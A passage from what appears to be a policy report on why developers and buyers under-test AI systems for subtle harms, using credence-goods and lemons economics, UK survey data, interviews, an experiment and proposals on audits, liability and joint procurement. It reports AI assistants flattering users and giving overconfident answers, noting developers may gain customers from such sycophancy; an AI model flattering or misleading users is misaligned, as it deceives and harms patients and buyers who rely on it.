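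That judgement depends most on how much risk the next dollar of severe-harm testing removes. Exercises with planted dangerous behaviours could help to estimate this. If extra testing kept finding faults that earlier rounds had missed, the case for moving more money into severe-harm testing would be strong. Longer trials could show whether the effects of flattery, overconfidence and dependence last and change what people do. If the effects fade within days, a smaller share of the budget would be enough for testing these harms. If people lose skills or relationships that they don't recover, part of the case for putting catastrophes first would also apply to these harms.

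## Why developers and buyers ask for too little testing

The calibration and pressure tests would cost a hospital about $14,000 in total, which is little compared with the cost of introducing an AI assistant. Yet developers' reports hardly ever include calibration results, and the hospital's manager may not think to ask for them. Economists have studied this kind of neglect for more than 50 years because it can arise in any market where buyers cannot see the quality of what they buy.

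### Goods whose quality stays hidden

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson sorted goods by when buyers learn their quality. Buyers can inspect a search good before they pay, but they learn the quality of an experience good by using it. *The Economics of Credence Goods* gives clothes as an example of a search good and wine as an example of an experience good.

Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the category of credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using them. For example, a driver whose car runs well after a repair still doesn't know whether it needed the new part, and the mechanic who diagnosed the problem profited from selling it. A developer that tests its own model is in a position similar to the mechanic's, since it profits if customers believe the model is sound.

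An AI assistant has qualities of all these kinds. The hospital can read the price and the list of languages before it signs a contract, and staff will learn within a week whether the assistant's answers are slow or rude. But a patient who never learns which answers were wrong cannot judge whether the assistant's confidence matches its accuracy, so calibration is a credence quality for the patient. Most latent harms involve qualities of this kind. Testing can let a buyer check such a quality before paying, for example by reading a published calibration result, but the buyer still has to know to look for the result and trust it.

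Flattery is harder to deal with than an ordinary credence problem because a flattered user often mistakes the flattery for quality, whereas a driver usually knows that he can't judge the repair. Harm to outsiders is a separate problem. The sister who loses out from one-sided advice isn't the customer, so a fault that harms only her doesn't make the product less valuable to the person paying for it.

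Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained how hidden quality can drive good products out of a market. His main example was used cars, where the seller knows whether a car is a bad one, or lemon, and the buyer doesn't. The same could happen with AI assistants sold to hospitals. Suppose half the suppliers test thoroughly and fix what they find, at a total cost of £85,000 per hospital, while the other half spend £50,000. A tested assistant is worth £100,000 to a hospital and an untested one £60,000. Hospitals can't tell them apart, so they offer the average, £80,000. The careful suppliers would lose £5,000 on every sale, so they leave the market. Hospitals end up with the worse product, although they would have paid the full cost of the better one.

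If more than five-eighths of suppliers were careful, the average value would cover their costs and they could stay. But any one of them could then save £35,000 by skipping the tests, and no hospital would notice.

A calibration test costs very little compared with training a model, so paying for one is unlikely to put a real developer out of business. A careful developer is more likely to stay in the market and drop the test. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns of the same pressure, in which responsible developers spend more on safety while less cautious ones can make similar claims for less.

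Akerlof also discussed institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, brand names and professional licences. Guarantees and brands protect people less well against latent harms, because customers can't claim for a fault they never discover, and a brand's reputation suffers only if somebody discovers the fault.

### When a test seems worth its cost

A buyer who cares only about money should order a test if

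believed probability × loss borne by the buyer × chance of detection > cost

Suppose a fault in the hospital's assistant would cause £1m of harm. The hospital would bear £200,000 of this in extra appointments and complaints, and patients, their families and other clinics would bear the rest. There is a 10% chance that the assistant has the fault, but the hospital's managers believe the chance is 2%. A £10,000 test would find the fault 80% of the time if it exists.

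| Who values the test | Believed probability | Loss they count | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital as it is | 2% | £200,000 | £3,200 |
| The hospital, if it knew the true risk | 10% | £200,000 | £16,000 |
| The hospital, if it had to pay for all the harm | 2% | £1m | £16,000 |
| Someone who knows the risk and counts everyone's losses | 10% | £1m | £80,000 |

The hospital therefore turns down a test whose value to society is eight times its price. At this price, it would buy the test if it either knew the true risk or had to pay for all the harm. If the test cost £20,000, neither change alone would be enough. An informed hospital would still value the test at only £16,000, because most of the harm falls on other people. If the price fell to £3,000, the hospital would buy the test without any other change.

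These figures hold only if a hospital that finds the fault can prevent all the harm. If it could prevent only half, every value in the table would halve.

Low estimates of the risk are to be expected with latent harms, because a manager may take a lack of complaints as good news.

A developer may also lose money by fixing a fault that testing reveals. Suppose it would bear £200,000 of the harm from a flattering model, but expects to lose £250,000 in subscriptions if it makes the model less flattering. It then has no commercial reason to run the test, even for free, so cheaper testing tools will not help. It may also prefer not to know, since a written result could later prove that it was aware of the problem.

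### What British businesses know about testing

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned a survey of 1,347 business leaders in seven industries, 30 interviews, and focus groups with 35 members of the public. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) reports how many of the business leaders were familiar with different ways of checking AI systems.

| Method | Share familiar with it |
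|---|---|
| Risk assessments | 98% |
| Performance testing | 94% |
| Compliance audits | 94% |
| Bias audits | 62% |
| Conformity assessments, which check a system against a standard | 61% |
| Model cards, which summarise how a model works and performs | 37% |
| Red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave | 35% |

In the survey, 62% of businesses said they were familiar with bias audits, but the survey didn't measure how many had ordered one. People may also claim to know a term because it sounds familiar, which is easier with "performance testing" than with "red teaming". Still, the 38% who weren't familiar with bias audits were unlikely to ask a supplier for one. The published results don't cover tests of calibration or sycophancy, which are more specialised and probably less well known.

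DSIT concludes that limited awareness of AI's risks is holding back demand for testing and related services. Most buyers of these services wanted to protect their reputation. The business leaders it interviewed worried mainly about physical, economic and psychological harm. Members of the public had similar concerns, and also feared job losses and the loss of human connection. They found bias harder to picture. One man asked, "How do you put that in AI and how do you measure that?" DSIT adds that businesses can't tell clearly from consumers' purchases which risks matter to consumers.

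This is reasonable evidence that awareness is low, but weaker evidence that low awareness causes the lack of testing. Demand was strongest in sectors such as finance and pharmaceuticals, where companies are sensitive to risk and already have other kinds of checks. Regulation and habit could explain both their greater demand and their greater awareness.

DSIT also wants the testing industry to grow, so its forecasts warrant some caution. It estimated that spending could rise by between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion if buyers' potential demand were met in full. That range is too wide to be much help in predicting how much testing businesses would actually buy.

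The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) followed ten months later and dealt mostly with the supply of testing. It names four obstacles for outside testers: doubts about the quality of their services, a shortage of skilled staff, poor access to information about the systems they test, and too little joint research. Firms may hold back information to protect trade secrets or meet deadlines. They may also do so because they don't know what risks their systems pose, so low awareness can weaken a test even after someone has ordered it.

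The government planned to begin by turning AI assurance into a profession, with a voluntary code of ethics and an agreed list of skills. It also announced an £11 million fund for new methods, with a first round due in spring 2026. It considered certifying testing processes and accrediting testing firms, but judged the market too immature. One difficulty was that cyber security certification under an international scheme had taken six months to a year on average, and many firms had opted out because of the cost.

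These plans address a real problem, because testing services are credence goods too. A hospital that pays for a bias audit can't easily tell a careful one from a useless one. DSIT cites a review in which 38% of AI governance tools mentioned, recommended or used faulty measures. A buyer who expects a test to be poor will think it unlikely to detect harm and may not buy it. Professional standards could give buyers more confidence in the tests, but they won't help a hospital identify which harms to worry about or make it bear more of the cost.

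### Why developers test some harms and not others

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people, five of them at for-profit companies. One of the five, who worked on model design, said companies often run evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another mentioned legal compliance and wanting to reduce risk, so that the company could decide how much to accept.

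A university researcher said companies pay more attention to toxic content than to bias because many fear damage to their reputation, and corporate managers already understand the risk of toxicity. Bias and worse performance for some groups are less obvious to them. A start-up employee said harmful content is also easier to define and measure, while other subjects are "fairly nebulous".

The decision rule can explain this difference. A toxic reply can become a damaging screenshot within minutes, so the company expects a loss and expects to bear it. Unequal advice to two patients may harm both of them more than a toxic reply would, but the company is less likely to suspect the harm or pay for it.

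Interviewees also mentioned practical obstacles that better incentives alone would not remove. One said that designing new evaluation frameworks was "incredibly time consuming", and another pointed to a lack of research staff. A non-profit developer could not work out its environmental impact properly because some companies that rent out computing power would not reveal where their data centres were.

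Ten interviews can't show how common any of these motives is. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts, and the interview guide included charts of the reporting trends to show participants before asking for explanations. But the participants work on evaluations, and their remarks fit the survey's finding that sensitive content gets the most consistent attention.

### An experiment with good and bad AI systems

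*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) studied how people choose among AI systems when some are lemons. Its 330 participants each made 30 decisions about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. The researchers expected people deciding on their own to be right about 55% of the time.

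Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, depending on the group. Some participants had no information. Others saw an accuracy score. It was low for two-thirds of the lemons but high for the rest, just as a model can do well on a benchmark but badly in use. A final group of 30, who faced nine lemons, also saw a data quality score, which let them identify the one good system.

The following figures are calculated from the published results. They combine the group that had no information with the group that had only accuracy scores, except in the last column, which compares the two groups.

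| Lemons among the ten systems | Chance that a system with a high accuracy score is good | Decisions handed to AI | Extra right answers per ten decisions with accuracy scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 60% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 67% | 48% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 25% | 33% | 0.3 (not statistically significant) |

People without information used AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when lemons were common. They learned little over the 30 rounds. Showing people accuracy scores didn't change how often they used AI, but it helped them avoid lemons. With six lemons, people who saw the scores did almost as well as they would have with three. With nine lemons, the scores helped much less because three of the four high-scoring systems were lemons.

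Full information had a larger effect. People who received it delegated 57.7% of their decisions to AI and got about three more answers right out of ten than people with no information. They still made over 40% of the decisions themselves, even though a system that was right 90% of the time was always available. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, distrust of AI or a wish to stay in control might explain this. A developer that proves its product is good may therefore win fewer customers than the evidence justifies, which weakens its reason to pay for the test.

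The experiment was easier than real life because participants learned after every decision whether the answer was right, which made the systems experience goods. Users get no such feedback about a latent harm and would presumably learn even less. The experiment also had fixed prices and no real sellers, so it couldn't show whether good suppliers leave the market.

### Whether demand appears without intervention

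Some people expect the market to solve much of this problem. Developers want to protect their reputations, their rivals would gladly expose a weakness, and hospitals and banks employ professionals who can ask hard questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives examples from other industries where demand for safety came partly from businesses. Manufacturers pay organisations such as Underwriters Laboratories to certify their products when customers avoid uncertified ones. Leaders of the American aviation industry supported a federal safety law in 1926 because they thought aircraft would not reach their commercial potential without it.

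The GPT-4o episode is the best example for latent harms. Without a new law requiring it, OpenAI published a sycophancy comparison within four months of the public complaints, and Anthropic later published its own rates.

If incidents create demand for testing, harms that have caused no scandal should be tested less. Poor calibration has caused no similar public outcry, and calibration is missing from recent model reports, which fits this prediction. But this compares only two harms, and public pressure can't explain everything, since Anthropic had already built its sycophancy evaluation by 2022.

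The episode also shows the limits of relying on incidents, because the milder flattery of the previous version didn't force OpenAI to act. A harm that people don't notice may never cause an incident. The United States began to require approval before drugs could be sold only after one called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. Overconfident advice from AI could harm as many people without anyone connecting the cases.

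Professional buyers don't always judge a product's quality better than other buyers do, as hospitals' use of Epic's first sepsis model showed. The second version performed better, which suggests that concern for reputation can push developers to improve qualities buyers can't see, once an outsider has measured them. However, there is no proof that criticism led to the improvement.

A developer may even gain customers by making its model flatter users or guess more, because people often prefer flattering replies, and leaderboards that count only right answers reward guessing. A company also bears only part of the damage from a scandal it causes. After contaminated milk poisoned children in China in 2008, distrust spread to other companies and lasted for years. The whole industry would gain from preventing a scandal like this, but each company would rather leave the expense to its competitors.

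The market creates demand for testing, but mostly for harms that people can already see. Independent research is therefore especially valuable for latent harms, because a published result can create demand for testing without a disaster happening first.

### Disclosure, audits, liability and insurance

Leaving developers to disclose test results voluntarily should in theory work well if tests are free and buyers can check the results. The developer with the best score publishes it to stand out. Buyers then assume that the silent developers are worse, so the best of those publishes too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst developer stays silent.

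The process depends on buyers assuming that a missing result is a bad one. A hospital that has never heard of calibration won't hold a missing calibration result against a supplier, so the supplier loses nothing by leaving it out. Compulsory disclosure avoids this problem. Erlei and colleagues cite studies in which prominent hygiene ratings improved restaurants' practices, and in which compulsory nutrition labels gave shoppers information that makers of unhealthy food had not volunteered. Public report cards for health-care providers, however, encouraged providers to select their patients. An AI developer could similarly improve its score by choosing easy questions, so any disclosure rule should also specify the test.

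Audits could check whether such results are true. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes giving independent experts access to confidential information so they can examine leading developers. It defines four levels of assurance. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lowest level and could rule out significant deception at the highest. The paper recommends the lowest level for all leading developers now and the next level soon for the most advanced. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

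The auditors would examine misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and what the proposal calls emergent social phenomena, which include emotional dependence on AI. That is broader than most outside testing today. But the proposal leaves out the gradual loss of skills, and it covers only companies that develop leading models or greatly extend them. It generally wouldn't cover a supplier that adds its own instructions to another company's model, even if those instructions made the assistant more flattering.

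An auditor also needs a standard to check against. The proposal notes that existing laws contain few detailed requirements, so auditors would rely heavily on companies' own policies and on industry practice. If a developer's policy never mentions calibration, an audit could confirm that the developer follows it and still miss the harm. The way auditors are paid can also be a problem. Financial auditors failed to stop the frauds at Enron and Wirecard, and the proposal warns against auditors earning most of their money from a few large clients. It recommends an oversight body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

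Liability would make the developer pay for more of the harm it causes, but only if victims discover the cause. Suppose one in 20 victims does so and wins compensation. A developer that causes £1m of harm then pays £50,000. With the probabilities in the hospital's example, the test would be worth only £4,000 to that developer, even if it knew the true risk. Fines for failing to run a required test would work better, because nobody would have to trace an individual injury to the model.

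Lawmakers should also avoid punishing developers for testing. If an unfavourable test result makes a lawsuit more likely to succeed, a developer has a reason not to run the test. Lawmakers could let a developer use a sound audit as evidence that it took reasonable care. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns against going much further, because a broad exemption from liability in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone else worse off.

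Insurers could require tests before they cover a developer or a hospital, or charge less to customers who use audited models. Some have instead begun to exclude harms caused by AI, because they have too little information to price the risk. If victims of latent harms rarely make claims, an insurer loses little by covering an untested model, so it has no strong reason to demand a test. Insurance is a more promising way to encourage testing for errors that customers discover later, such as faulty code.

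### Whether current laws reach subtle harms

Lawmakers could also require testing directly, but recent laws on leading AI models concentrate on severe risks. *Frontier AI Auditing* compares its four categories with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. It finds that the EU code partly covers emergent social phenomena and that the state laws don't cover them. The EU code fully covers unintended behaviour, and the state laws partly cover it. But this category is about behaviour that could plausibly cause large-scale harm, so even full coverage doesn't mean that developers have to measure everyday overconfidence.

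California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Harm to a thousand patients who each got one bad answer over a year would not meet that definition, however serious the total. The EU code requires makers of the most powerful models always to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. Flattery could contribute to manipulation, but a developer could assess manipulation without measuring how often its model gives in to a mistaken patient.

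Laws on particular products can address subtler harms. Another California law, SB 243, has applied to companion chatbots since January 2026. It requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know are minors to take breaks. These measures may protect some vulnerable people, but the law doesn't require anyone to measure whether users become dependent.

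### What buyers can do together

Hospitals can act before lawmakers do by sharing the cost of a test. Suppose ten hospitals plan to use the same assistant in the same way, and each has the low estimate of risk from the earlier example, so each values the test at £3,200. If the test costs £20,000, it is too expensive for any one of them. If they split the cost, each pays £2,000, and the test is worth buying even though none of them knows the true risk or bears most of the harm.

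Each hospital would still prefer the other nine to pay, so voluntary sharing may fail. A purchasing body that buys for all of them can avoid this by including the test in the contract. It can also employ someone who knows which harms to look for, which a small hospital often can't afford. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends something similar for governments, which could require audits before they buy AI for high-stakes uses such as health care.

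The contract has to name the behaviours to be tested and the measures to be used. A supplier that promises only to "test for safety" could meet its obligation with a good score on a test for harmful content. The hospitals should ask for results on calibration on patients' questions, the rate at which the assistant gives in to mistaken patients, and matched comparisons between groups, all on the version they will use. They should also require new results after each major update, and the right to publish all results so that other buyers can use them.
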